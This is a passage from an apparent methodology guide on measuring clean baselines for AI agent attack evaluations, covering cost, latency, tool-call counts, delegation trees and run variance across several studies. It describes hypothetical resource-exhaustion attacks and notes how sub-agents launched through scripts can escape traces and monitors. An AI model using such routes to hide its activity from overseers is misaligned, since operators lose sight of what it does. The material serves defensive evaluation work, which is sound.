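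The leaderboard plots accuracy against dollars and against tokens. The two plots can differ sharply because token prices vary so much between models. On the date the leaderboard uses for prices, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using prices from a single date makes costs comparable across runs, but repeating a run today may cost a different amount.

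Kapoor and colleagues found two problems that apply to any cost baseline. The logging software they relied on had serious bugs, so it is worth checking the logged total against the provider's invoice. Some providers also replace a model behind the same address without notice, and resellers may serve differently compressed versions under one name, so the model can change while the price table stays correct.

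A saved trace should contain the token counts for each model call as well as the total dollar cost. Anyone can later use the counts to price clean and attacked runs from the same price table. A dollar total alone can't be converted to different prices because it doesn't show how much was for output or cached input.

### When fewer tokens cost more

Removing tokens can raise an agent's bill, although much of the advice on saving money with agents assumes that it lowers it. In their case study from November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues cite an example in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%. They explain that the agent used extra turns to diagnose problems and reread what the software had removed.

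Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Code on 103 tasks with and without software that shortens tool outputs, making 712 runs in each condition. The most aggressive software cut the tool outputs from 5.62 million tokens to 3.46 million, but the average cost per task rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). The agent took an average of 4.69 turns instead of 4.46, and its success rate did not clearly change. Weinberger and Hozez are cautious about what caused the cost increase.

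This is partly because there was little to save. Tool outputs accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of them would save roughly 1.3% if nothing else changed. The harness's own instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about three quarters of the cost. Each extra turn resends them, so a few extra turns can cancel the saving.

The experiment supports the conclusion that this software lowered one token count and raised the bill, but it can't establish that those extra turns were the cause. Weinberger and Hozez present them only as a possible mechanism. The software also reordered search results and added hints about which files to read, so removing tokens was not the only change. The reduction was also very uneven. Of the 100 tasks they examined on Haiku, 87 had their tool outputs cut by less than 0.1%, and the size of the cut correlated only weakly with the change in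 a task's cost (0.15, with an interval that includes zero). The token figures are estimates, because the software counted tokens with a different tokenizer from the provider's.

Token counts can still track cost well when differences in usage are large. At JetBrains, ranking engineers by tokens and by the company's internal cost units gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the heavy users consumed about 71 times as many tokens as the light ones. An attack that multiplies usage a hundredfold will show up in both tokens and dollars. If an attack adds only 10% to the token count, or even doubles it, the evaluator can't assume that cost has changed by the same proportion, or in the same direction.

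### What a run's duration includes

Latency looks simpler because a clock measures it directly. But "how long did the agent take?" can refer to several quantities:

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Everything from the first input to the stop |
| Model time | The model reading input and producing output |
| Tool time | Tools carrying out the agent's requests |
| Summed working time | Model time plus tool time for all agents, including work done in parallel |
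| Queueing | Requests waiting for a free server |
| Waiting for a person | From the agent's question to the answer |

For example, an agent might plan for 10 seconds, start three sub-agents that work in parallel for 20, 30 and 60 seconds, and merge their results in 5 seconds. The user would wait 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 seconds. The total working time would be 10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 5 = 125 seconds.

Now suppose an attack makes the shortest sub-agent work for 50 seconds instead of 20. The summed working time rises to 155 seconds, but the user still waits 75 seconds because the longest sub-agent still finishes last. If the attack adds the same 30 seconds to the longest sub-agent instead, the sum is also 155 seconds, but the user waits 105 seconds. Wall-clock time is the right measure of harm to the user, while summed working time is closer to the load on the operator's systems. When computing the sum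 from a trace, the evaluator should add only the durations of model calls and tool calls, because an agent's span already includes the time of the calls beneath it.

Queueing time is harder to separate from model time. A customer of a commercial provider usually sees only when a request left and when the response arrived, so the measured model time includes any time spent in a queue. Operators who run their own servers can log queueing time and model time separately, which makes a large difference to the measured model time.

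In *AgentServeSim*, Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) present a simulator of the servers that run agents' models. To check it, they replayed 50 recorded runs of a coding agent on real servers. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. Every replay used the recorded inputs, output lengths and tool durations, so the agent's behaviour was the same each time. With the same 70-billion-parameter model and a new run starting every 50 seconds on average, the mean run took 155 seconds on one type of graphics processor and 3,495 seconds on another.

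On the slower system, each model call waited in a queue for 35.2 seconds on average. Each run had about 57 calls, so queueing took about 2,000 seconds per run, more than half the total. The tools took about 60 seconds per run on either system. Run time depended on load as well as hardware. When runs started five times as often, the mean run time rose from 155 to 182 seconds on the faster system and from 3,495 to 5,825 seconds on the slower one.

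Suppose an attack adds a minute of tool time to each of these runs and doesn't affect the queues. Latency rises by 39% on the faster system and by less than 2% on the slower one, but tool time rises by a minute over its baseline on both. Reporting the seconds added to each part of the run is therefore more informative than reporting a single percentage for the whole run.

How time divides between models and tools also varies by application. In controlled tests by Chang and colleagues, tools and their environments took about as much time as the models, or more, in five of ten applications. They point out that the same application can seem limited by its model or by its tools, depending on which runs on slow machines. A latency baseline should therefore record the hardware and where each component runs, as far as the evaluator can find out.

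### Why the average pause misleads

Tool pauses show why a baseline needs the whole distribution. Rajib and colleagues give figures for the SWE-bench runs and for a second set of recorded runs on tasks from BFCL:

| Pause for a tool | SWE-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 s | 1.06 s |
| Mean | 1.09 s | 1.39 s |
| 99th percentile | 18.6 s | 5.7 s |

On SWE-bench, the median pause is 0.20 seconds and the 99th percentile is 18.6 seconds. The mean is 1.09 seconds, and the longest 1% of pauses contribute at least 17% of it. Because the mean is more than five times the median, it doesn't represent either a typical pause or a long one. It is also close to the BFCL mean, even though the typical BFCL pause is five times longer and very long pauses there are much less extreme.

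One hypothetical attack on the SWE-bench agent adds a second to every pause, and another adds 50 seconds to a random 2% of pauses. Both raise the mean pause from 1.09 to 2.09 seconds, so an evaluator with only the mean could not tell them apart. The first raises the median from 0.20 to 1.20 seconds, while the second leaves it almost unchanged and pushes the 99th percentile above 50 seconds. A user would probably notice the first as general sluggishness and the second as an occasional freeze.

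The mean is still the right figure for totals. With about 57 pauses per run, the mean gives roughly 62 seconds of tool time, while the median would give 11. The pause figures don't measure how much whole runs differ from one another.

Long delays may also be rarer in benchmarks than in real work. Rajib and colleagues cite TraceLab, a study of two coding agents in production, where only 4% of tool calls took more than a minute, but those calls accounted for 85% of total tool time. On SWE-bench, fewer than 1% of pauses exceeded 19 seconds. An alarm with a threshold based on the benchmark runs would often go off for agents like those in TraceLab, whose ordinary work includes minute-long tests and builds.

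### Time when nobody is working

The longest pauses often come between active steps, when no model or tool is running. Chang and colleagues examined production traces from three applications, with 178,799 sessions in a single day, and found sessions that waited minutes to hours between steps while keeping their conversation, files and tool state ready. Controlled benchmarks do not show these waits because they run each task straight through to the end.

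Time spent waiting for a person can hide changes in an agent's latency. Suppose the invoice agent works for 50 seconds, then asks the clerk to approve the draft, and the clerk answers 40 minutes later. The wall-clock time is 40 minutes and 50 seconds. If an attack doubles the agent's work to 100 seconds, wall-clock time rises by only 2%, which is far less than the clerk's response time could vary from one run to the next.

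A gap between two model calls can be a pause within the agent's work or a wait for the user, and its length alone doesn't show which. Arya and colleagues found median gaps of 6 to 10 seconds in all four Microsoft applications they studied, even though some of these make long chains of calls on their own and one is mainly a chat service. For three of the four, the median combines pauses within the agent's work with pauses before the user's next message. To separate them, the harness needs to record a span that opens when the agent asks a person for something and closes when the answer arrives.

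The evaluator can then subtract this waiting time from the latency of the agent's work, but should still record it. An attack could make the agent ask for approval ten times instead of once. The extra requests would use few tokens and little working time, and most of the harm would fall on the clerk, who has to keep answering.

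## Measuring tool calls and delegation depth

Counting tool calls doesn't require a price table or a clock, as measuring cost or latency does, but two careful people can still get totals for the same trace that differ by a factor of two. The count of four for the invoice run includes the sub-agent's two calls and excludes the request that started the sub-agent. Some harnesses pass that request through a tool, so their logs would show five.

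### What counts as one call

Most of the disagreement arises because one request from a model can set off several pieces of work. It helps to keep two counts. Requests are the tool calls that any agent in the run writes. Operations are the separate actions that outside software attempts in response. Five cases need a rule:

- If the agent sees an error and asks again, it has made a new request. If the harness repeats the call by itself, only the number of operations goes up.
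- A failed call counts as a request, and also as an operation if it reached the outside software.
- Calls that the model issues together in one response count separately. The number of model calls shows how far the agent bundled them.
- A script counts as one request, however many operations it triggers.
- Calls by sub-agents count towards the run's total. The request that starts a sub-agent belongs with the delegation statistics instead.

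An invented trace of a month-end check shows how far the two counts can diverge:

| Part of the trace | Requests | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A ledger search that the harness repeats twice after timeouts | 1 | 3 |
| Three files that the agent opens together | 3 | 3 |
| A script that queries the bank 12 times | 1 | 12 |
| Four searches by a sub-agent, one of which fails | 4 | 4 |
| Saving the draft | 1 | 1 |
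| Total | 10 | 23 |

Both totals are defensible, but an attack can affect them differently. If an attack makes the script query the bank 120 times, the number of requests stays at 10 but the number of operations rises from 23 to 131. If the agent drops the script and makes the 12 queries one by one, requests rise from 10 to 21 but the bank still handles 12 queries. Requests are a better measure of how often the agent had to decide something, and operations are a better measure of the load on other people's systems. An evaluator who can record only one should use the same one for clean and attacked runs.

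Whether to count failed calls matters most when something has gone wrong. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families on five benchmarks. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma with its reasoning mode switched off tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. Excluding failed calls would remove about 2,630 of these attempts from the count and hide the loop the agent was stuck in.

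Tool calls are hardest to record when a script makes them. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) describes an example in the Code Mode of DeepSeek Harness, software for running agents. In this mode, a program's calls can stay inside the program, and only the final result enters the model's history. Counting tool calls from the saved conversation then gives one call, however many the program made.

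### How long ordinary runs get

The best public figures on everyday use come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). *TraceLab* covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for their own work between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is again a whole conversation, in which the user makes one or more requests, such as repairing a failing test. The agent works on each request in steps, and each step consists of one model call and any tool calls that follow from it. A request is the closest match to a run because it is a user's task.

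| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests per session | 9.2 | 1 | 18 | 137 |
| Steps that follow a tool result, per session | 73.6 | 15 | 135 | 1,107 |
| Tool calls per session | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Steps that follow a tool result, per user request | 7.8 | 1 | 20 | 86 |
| Tool calls per user request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Tool calls per step | 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

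The typical session contains a single request, but the longest 1% contain 137 or more, which pulls the mean up to about 9. How unusual a run looks therefore depends heavily on whether it is compared with requests or sessions. An attacked run with 100 tool calls has 50 times as many as the median request, though it would not be in the top 1% of ordinary requests. It has four times as many as the median session and about as many as the average session.

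Steps are a poor substitute for tool calls when comparing harnesses. The totals that Zhu and colleagues give for each agent work out to about 1.34 tool calls per step for Codex and 1.01 for Claude Code, so counting steps would understate how active Codex was.

These developers include the researchers themselves, so the sample leans towards people who build and test computer systems. But the long tail is unlikely to be unique to them, because it also appears on benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues count turns, in each of which the agent makes one or more tool calls and gets the results. Most combinations of model and benchmark averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, but the longest run took 786.

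The Gemma configuration with the failing edits averaged 108.8 turns on ADE-Bench, with a standard deviation of 178.7. With reasoning switched on, the same model averaged 18.0 turns, with a standard deviation of 15.3. An attack that pushed a run to 100 turns would be conspicuous in the second configuration, but in the first the run would still be shorter than the clean average. Clean and attacked runs should therefore use the same reasoning setting.

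### The same count from different work

Two runs with equal counts may have little else in common. Suppose that in clean runs of the invoice task, 50% of tool calls are searches, 30% are reads and 20% are writes, while in attacked runs the shares are 80%, 10% and 10% (all invented). A simple measure of the difference is

distance = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of tool i in the two sets of runs. Here it is ½ · (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the calls would have to go to a different tool for the mixes to match. The measure is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tool in common. It would have picked up the messaging attack in *OverServe*, where 38 of 42 calls were status checks, even if the total had stayed at its usual level.

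The mix of tools can also stay the same while the order changes. One agent might search, read, edit and test, then repeat those four steps. Another might search twice, read twice, edit twice and test twice. Both make eight calls with the same share for each tool, but none of the seven consecutive pairs in the first run repeat a tool, while four do in the second. The share of repeated pairs takes little space to store and rises sharply when an agent gets stuck.

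Tool calls in clean runs follow a typical order. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly read and explore early in a task, then shift towards running commands and writing. An attack that made an agent explore again after it had started writing would break this pattern. The total number of calls might not rise, though, if the agent also skipped its usual tests.

Tool names are an unreliable basis for either comparison. In the developers' sessions, each agent's three most-used tools accounted for more than 80% of its calls. For Claude Code these were Bash, Read and Edit. Bash runs any shell command, so a Bash call can search a folder, run a test or delete a file. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that one of them, mini-swe-agent, does everything through a single shell tool, while another has 37 kinds of action. Sorting calls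 by purpose (read, search, edit, execute) gives a baseline that still works when tool names change, though someone has to write and check the sorting rules.

The mix of tool calls reflects the harness as much as the model. Weinberger and Hozez found that, on matched tasks, tests made up about half of all tool calls under Claude Code and 22% under another harness, PI.DEV.

### When cost and tool calls part ways

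Cost can rise while the number of tool calls barely changes. Weinberger and Hozez made 4,644 runs on 24 coding tasks with differently worded prompts, using seven models and two harnesses. They had a model read the recorded reasoning, without seeing which prompt the agent had received, and mark wasted work. Runs in which the agent worked out a solution and then discarded it had a median cost about 1.9 times that of other runs, but a median of 8 tool calls compared with 7.

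Repeated checking raised both measures, but by very different amounts:

| Level of redundant checking | Runs | Median cost relative to level 0 | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,585 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 8 |
| 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15 |

An evaluator with a baseline only for tool calls would see a 2.5-fold increase at the highest level and miss most of an 18-fold increase.

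However, the runs were not assigned to these groups at random. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV, so if most of the heavy checking happened under Claude Code, the harness would explain part of the gap. The prompt comparison is cleaner because it pairs runs with the same task, model and harness. A prompt asking for deep thought increased recorded reasoning about 2.2-fold but had no clear effect on tool calls (p = 0.26).

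Tool calls can also rise sharply while token use barely changes. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with and without permission to start sub-agents. On ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a command-line program, Claude Code averaged 68.3 shell calls working alone and 608.2 with sub-agents. It used 6.18 million tokens alone and 6.02 million with sub-agents, so an evaluator looking only at tokens would have missed the ninefold increase in shell calls. Tokens per shell call fell from about 90,000 to 10,000. One likely reason is that a new sub-agent starts with a short context, so each of its calls re-sends much less text.

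### Delegation as a tree

When agents start other agents, the run forms a tree. The first agent is at the root with depth 0, and every sub-agent is one deeper than the agent that started it. Four statistics describe the tree:

- Maximum depth, D, is the run's delegation depth.
- The number of agents, N, includes the first one.
- The width at depth k, written n_k, is the number of agents at that depth, so N = n₀ + n₁ + … + n_D.
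- The peak, P, is the largest number of agents working at the same moment.

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents a harness of the same name that runs each agent as a separate operating-system process. In one exploratory run, an agent had to find the one unusual file among 1,000 in eight turns, too few to open every file in sequence. It started 10 sub-agents, some of which started 25 more in total. So n₀ = 1, n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 25, which gives N = 36 sessions on three levels. The maximum depth is 2, because depth counts the hand-overs between the top and bottom levels.

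No single statistic can stand in for the others. A chain of three agents has the same depth as Ke's run, 2, with a twelfth of the agents. If one agent starts 35 sub-agents directly, N is 36, as in Ke's run, but the depth is 1. The peak can't be read from the tree because it depends on when each agent started and stopped. For an attack evaluation, N is probably the closest of the four to a measure of cost, and P to a measure of the load on shared limits, such as the number of requests a provider accepts per minute. D shows how many hand-overs someone would have to trace to find out who asked for what.

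Replacing an agent with a fresh copy of itself needs its own counting rule. In Quine, an agent can do this when its context fills up, and the copy continues the same task. Ke reports a run with nine such renewals. The depth is still 0 because no agent handed part of the task to another, but a program that counts conversations would report ten agents.

### How limits shape the distribution

The harness often limits how deep a delegation tree can get. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built SearchSwarm, a research agent whose sub-agents have the same search tools as the main agent but lack the tool for starting sub-agents, so no run can exceed a depth of 1. Yuan and colleagues also allowed no nested sub-agents in Claude Code.

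In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) give every sub-agent the same powers as its parent and cap recursion at a configurable limit, 3 by default. An evaluator should check whether each harness's limit applies to hand-overs or to levels of agents, since three levels allow only two hand-overs, a depth of 2. Li and colleagues report that Codex also permits nested delegation, so an evaluator should record any limit in the version under test.

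Lossless Context Management (LCM), a system that manages an agent's memory, sets no fixed limit on delegation depth (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026). Before a sub-agent can start another one, it must state which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the harness blocks the request. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that every hand-over therefore shrinks the task, so the chain has to end, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests. The argument holds only if the sub-agents actually divide the work as stated. A model that keeps only a trivial share each time could still produce a long chain, and even a chain that must end has no maximum length.

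Where there is a fixed limit, runs pile up at it, because every run that would have gone deeper stops at the same value. Here are 100 clean and 100 attacked runs from an invented harness with a limit of 3:

| Depth | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 51 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 (the limit) | 8 | 40 |

The median is 0 and the maximum is 3 in both columns, so neither statistic reveals the attack. The mean rises from 0.73 to 1.33, but nobody knows how deep the 40 runs that reached the limit would have gone without it. The share of runs at the limit rises from 8% to 40%, which is the clearest sign of a change, and evaluators should report it next to any average. The harness should also log each refused attempt to start a sub-agent. The evaluator can then distinguish runs that needed exactly three hand-overs from those in which an agent tried to make more, and treat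 the capped values as the analysis plan prescribes.

Time limits have a similar effect on every count. In one ProgramBench run that Li and colleagues describe, the agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes. After 17.5 minutes it started 20 sub-agents at once and waited for all of them. Two reported back, and the deadline cut off the other 18. Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged between 38.7 and 40.1 minutes on this benchmark, with or without sub-agents, so most of their runs probably ended at or near the deadline. If so, their tool-call counts partly measure how much work fits into 40 minutes.

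### Sub-agents in three coding agents

Li and colleagues also measured how often agents choose to delegate. In July 2026 they chose three pairings of agent and model. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5, Kimi Code on Kimi K3 and Codex on GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted 354 programming tasks once with sub-agents enabled and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs costing about $20,780. One hundred of the tasks were short repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 254 came from four benchmarks with much larger jobs.

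With sub-agents enabled, harder tasks led to more delegation on average:

| Difficulty | Sub-agents per run, mean | Peak overlap, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.69 | 3.66 |
| Medium | 7.53 | 4.61 |
| Hard | 15.84 | 6.70 |

Most of this increase comes from LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest jobs, which supplied 13 of the 89 hard tasks but 62.9% of the sub-agents created on hard tasks. Without LoopsBench, agents created about 6.9 sub-agents per hard task and 6.3 per easy one. A baseline for "hard tasks" would therefore depend mainly on how many LoopsBench tasks it contained. After correcting for 30 tests, Li and colleagues report a significant link between difficulty and delegation in only two settings.

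The agents differed far more than the difficulty levels did. These are the averages on hard LoopsBench tasks, with the Codex figures worked out from the three-agent averages:

| Agent | Sub-agents per run | Peak overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 133.69 | 25.46 |
| Kimi Code | 67.00 | 37.46 |
| Codex | about 3.9 | about 2.4 |

Claude Code created twice as many sub-agents as Kimi Code but had fewer open at once. Claude Code writes a workflow whose successive stages each start new groups, while Kimi Code tends to launch one large batch. Codex starts sub-agents individually and keeps part of the work for its main agent. In 24.3% of its runs, it created sub-agents that never overlapped. A monitor that raised an alarm at 20 sub-agents might suit Codex but would go off constantly for the other two.

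The peak in this study is the largest number of sub-agents open at the same time, meaning created but not yet terminated. A sub-agent that has finished its work but stays open still counts, so the number working may be lower. Clean and attacked runs need the same definition, or an attack that only left idle sub-agents open would look like a sharp increase in work.

Li and colleagues do not report how deep the trees were, although at least one of their runs included a nested sub-agent. They have released event records for each run, so others may be able to work out the depths. Other published evidence on depth is very thin. Ke's tree comes from a single run, both Lan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues rule out nesting, and descriptions of limits show only how deep a harness allows agents to nest. Evaluators will have to measure the distribution for their own agent, and can't yet check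 it against a published one.

### Sub-agents that the trace misses

A recorded depth can be too low because a harness usually records only the sub-agents it starts itself. In Quine, an agent normally delegates through a dedicated tool, but it can also start another copy of Quine with a shell command. A program that counts uses of the delegation tool would record that command as an ordinary shell call and miss the sub-agent.

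In Lumer and Paul's design, the parent agent starts sub-agents mainly by writing a script that runs them in parallel, which avoids the provider's limit on tool calls per turn. In their example, the script starts one sub-agent for each of a document's 1,772 entries. The parent makes one shell call and receives only the combined output, so its own record contains none of the sub-agents' tool calls. Unless the sub-agents report to the parent's trace, that trace shows only one of the run's 1,773 agents.

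A missing link in the middle of a delegation chain makes one run look like two shallower ones. Suppose agent A starts B, B runs a script that starts C, and C starts D. The run has a depth of 3. If the script does not pass on the trace identifier, the evaluator finds one trace with A and B and another with C and D, so the baseline records two runs of depth 1 instead of one run of depth 3. The same happens when B calls an agent on another company's system that starts a new trace. An attack that moved delegation from the harness's own tool to scripts could make the recorded depth fall while the true depth rose.

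On a single machine, the harness can store the run's identifier and the current depth in environment variables, which are settings that a new process copies from the one that started it. Ke notes that these variables persist when an agent starts a sub-agent and when an agent is renewed. Each new agent adds one to the depth it inherited, even if a script started it. The method fails if the script clears the variables, and it does not work across machines.

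Evaluators can also check the trace against the provider's records. Yuan and colleagues gave each agent process its own access key and grouped all model calls by key. If sub-agents inherit the key, a call that appears under it but not in the trace suggests that an agent is missing from the trace. This check can correct the totals but not the depth, because the key doesn't show which agent started which. When a run hands work to a system the evaluator can't inspect, the evaluator can report only a minimum, such as "depth at least 2".

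## How much normal behaviour varies and how many runs a baseline needs

The number of clean runs a baseline needs depends on how much those runs vary. They vary partly because some tasks take more work than others, and partly because an agent may do the same task differently each time. Evaluators should measure these two sources of variation separately. Repeating a few tasks many times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on those tasks, but reveals little about untested tasks.

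For the cost of a run, a simple model is

log(cost) = overall level + task effect + run effect

The task effect is the same in every run of a task, while the run effect is new each time. Adding 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the cost multiplies the cost by about 1.1, and adding 0.69 doubles it.

### Thirtyfold at most, twofold on average

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight models the same 500 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and ran each model on each problem four times in the same harness. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same problem, but the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

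The two figures can both be true because the first, 30×, is the largest difference among 4,000 groups of four runs (eight models on 500 problems), and the second is an average. If 499 problems had a ratio of 1.94 and one had a ratio of 30, the average would still be 2.0.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 30× extreme, though. If the logarithms of the costs followed the same bell curve in every group, a typical ratio of 2 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.34, and the largest of 4,000 ratios would be around 7. Costs may vary much more on some problems than on others, or a few runs may have gone badly wrong, for example because the agent gave up at once or got stuck. The 30× may also include differences between models, since the abstract says only that the runs were "on the same task". The twofold figure is the safer guide to run-to-run variation because it compares runs by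 the same model.

The expensive runs of a problem contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files than the cheaper ones, and accuracy levelled off while cost kept rising. Clean agents also repeat themselves, so repetition in a single run is weak evidence of an attack.

### Three later studies

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, used far fewer tasks and far more repeats. The model Kimi K3 attempted five SWE-bench tasks, each with 12 descriptions and three levels of reasoning effort. It attempted each combination 15 times, for 2,700 runs in total. Within a combination, the typical geometric standard deviation of cost was 1.34 (a standard deviation of 0.29 on the log scale), so roughly two thirds of runs would fall within a factor of 1.34 of the usual cost.

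The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. When the average cost rose tenfold, the spread rose about twelvefold (a slope of 1.08 on logarithmic axes). Rewording the task changed its cost but had no measurable effect on the spread relative to the average.

The five tasks had median costs between $0.11 and $1.16. The logarithms of these medians have a standard deviation of 0.97, more than three times the run-to-run figure. Five tasks are far too few to establish this ratio, but it is a plausible starting point for planning.

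*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) used a design close to that of an attack evaluation, with messy code in place of the attack. The study built pairs of software projects that behaved the same but differed in how tidy the code was. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times each on the tidy and messy versions, for 660 trials in all. Among ten identical trials, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. In the most extreme case, ten trials of one task on the tidy version used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

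Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise, and a rough calculation supports them. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.3, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.3 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.13. Two sets of ten runs under identical conditions would then differ by 10% or more nearly half the time.

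This noise alone produced a 3.8% difference in input tokens on their six control tasks, which touched only code that was the same in both versions. An attack evaluation can measure its own noise in a similar way by comparing one half of its clean runs with the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

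*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports the most repeated runs. In its main experiment, six pairings of an agent with a model each tried 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The main outcome was the quality of the predictions. Among runs that followed the rules, the quality score typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing, while the six pairings' averages spanned 0.0095. An evaluator comparing two agents on the same model with three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher in 28% to 44% of cases. The paper estimates that telling such agents apart reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

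The cost figures come from a smaller experiment with three runs per pairing. In the median pairing, the most expensive run cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. One agent's runs cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09, but the share of input that came from the cache also varied, from 56% to 89%, so some of the cost variation probably came from caching rather than the agent's behaviour.

These ratios can't be compared directly, because the gap between the largest and smallest run tends to widen as the number of runs grows. Dividing the logarithm of each ratio by the gap expected from a bell curve gives an approximate common measure:

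| Study | Runs per group | Most expensive ÷ cheapest | Approximate standard deviation of log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | 10 | 2.5 (input tokens) | 0.30 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 3 | 2.2 | 0.47 |

Given this and Smékal's 0.29, 0.3 is a reasonable first guess for coding agents, and perhaps 0.5 where caching is erratic. Other kinds of work may differ. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated each of 48 tasks from four benchmarks eight or 16 times, so the variation is not limited to one test set.

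### Medians, percentiles and means

Costs usually have a long right tail, because a run can cost many times the usual amount but can't cost less than zero. Suppose the median run costs $1 and the natural logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between tasks and 0.3 between runs of the same task. The combined standard deviation is √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04. The average cost is then $1.72, the 90th percentile $3.81 and the 99th percentile $11.35. The standard deviation in dollars is $2.42, so a normal range of one standard deviation either side of the average would include negative costs.

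The median describes an ordinary run better than the mean does, and the upper percentiles show how expensive clean runs can get. A log scale suits comparisons because the spread in dollars rises with the average cost, as Smékal found. On that scale, cheap and expensive tasks vary by similar amounts, so a few expensive tasks don't dominate the result.

The mean is still the right figure for estimating a total bill, as it is for total tool time. Ten thousand of these runs would cost about $17,200, but an operator who budgeted from the median would set aside only $10,000. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) makes the same point about electricity demand, using similar long-tailed distributions to model requests to language models.

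Logarithms can also hide rare but severe damage. Imagine an attack that multiplies the cost of a random 5% of runs by 100 and has no effect on the others:

| Statistic | Clean | Attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.00 | $1.07 | 1.07 |
| Geometric mean | $1.00 | $1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mean | $1.72 | $10.26 | 5.95 |
| 99th percentile | $11.35 | $241 | 21 |

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back to dollars. An evaluator who reported only the geometric mean would describe a sixfold increase in the bill as a 26% increase. It is safer to report all four and to decide beforehand which one to use for the main claim.

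Outlier filters need the same care. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped every trial that was more than 50% away from its group's median, which removed 9.7% of trials. If log costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, such a filter would remove about 9.9% of runs. Nearly nine tenths of these would be expensive runs, because 1.5 times the median is much closer to the median on a log scale than half the median is. This filter can be sensible in a study of typical use, but in an attack evaluation it would delete nearly all the runs that the attack in the table affected.

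A tight limit on run length also cuts off the tail of the distribution. Smékal first stopped runs at 60 turns, which ended 112 of them early. When he repeated those runs with a limit of 120, all but four finished. The first limit mostly affected runs with the shortest task descriptions. These runs used more resources than the others, and the limit would have hidden some of that use.

### More tasks or more repeats

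Suppose an evaluator runs T randomly chosen tasks R times each and averages the log costs. The variance of that average is

variance = σ²_task / T + σ²_run / (T · R)

where σ_task and σ_run are the standard deviations of the task and run effects. The square root of the variance is the standard error. Repeats reduce only the second term, because running an expensive task again does not make it any more typical. With standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3, four ways of spending 200 runs give very different results:

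| Tasks × runs | Task part | Run part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 0.1000 | 0.00045 | 0.317 |
| 50 × 4 | 0.0200 | 0.00045 | 0.143 |
| 100 × 2 | 0.0100 | 0.00045 | 0.102 |
| 200 × 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00045 | 0.074 |

With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the typical cost is a factor of about 1.32 in either direction. With 200 tasks, it is about 1.16. Running each of the 50 tasks only once would give a standard error of 0.148, so the other 150 runs in the 50 × 4 design reduce it by only 0.005.

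According to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), further repeats hardly help once the run variance divided by R, the number of runs per task, is much smaller than the task variance. For these costs, that is already true with a single run, and even unlimited repeats could remove only 8% of the variance. Repeats can help more with success rates. In Miller's example of pass-or-fail questions with evenly spread difficulty, a second attempt at each question reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by two thirds.

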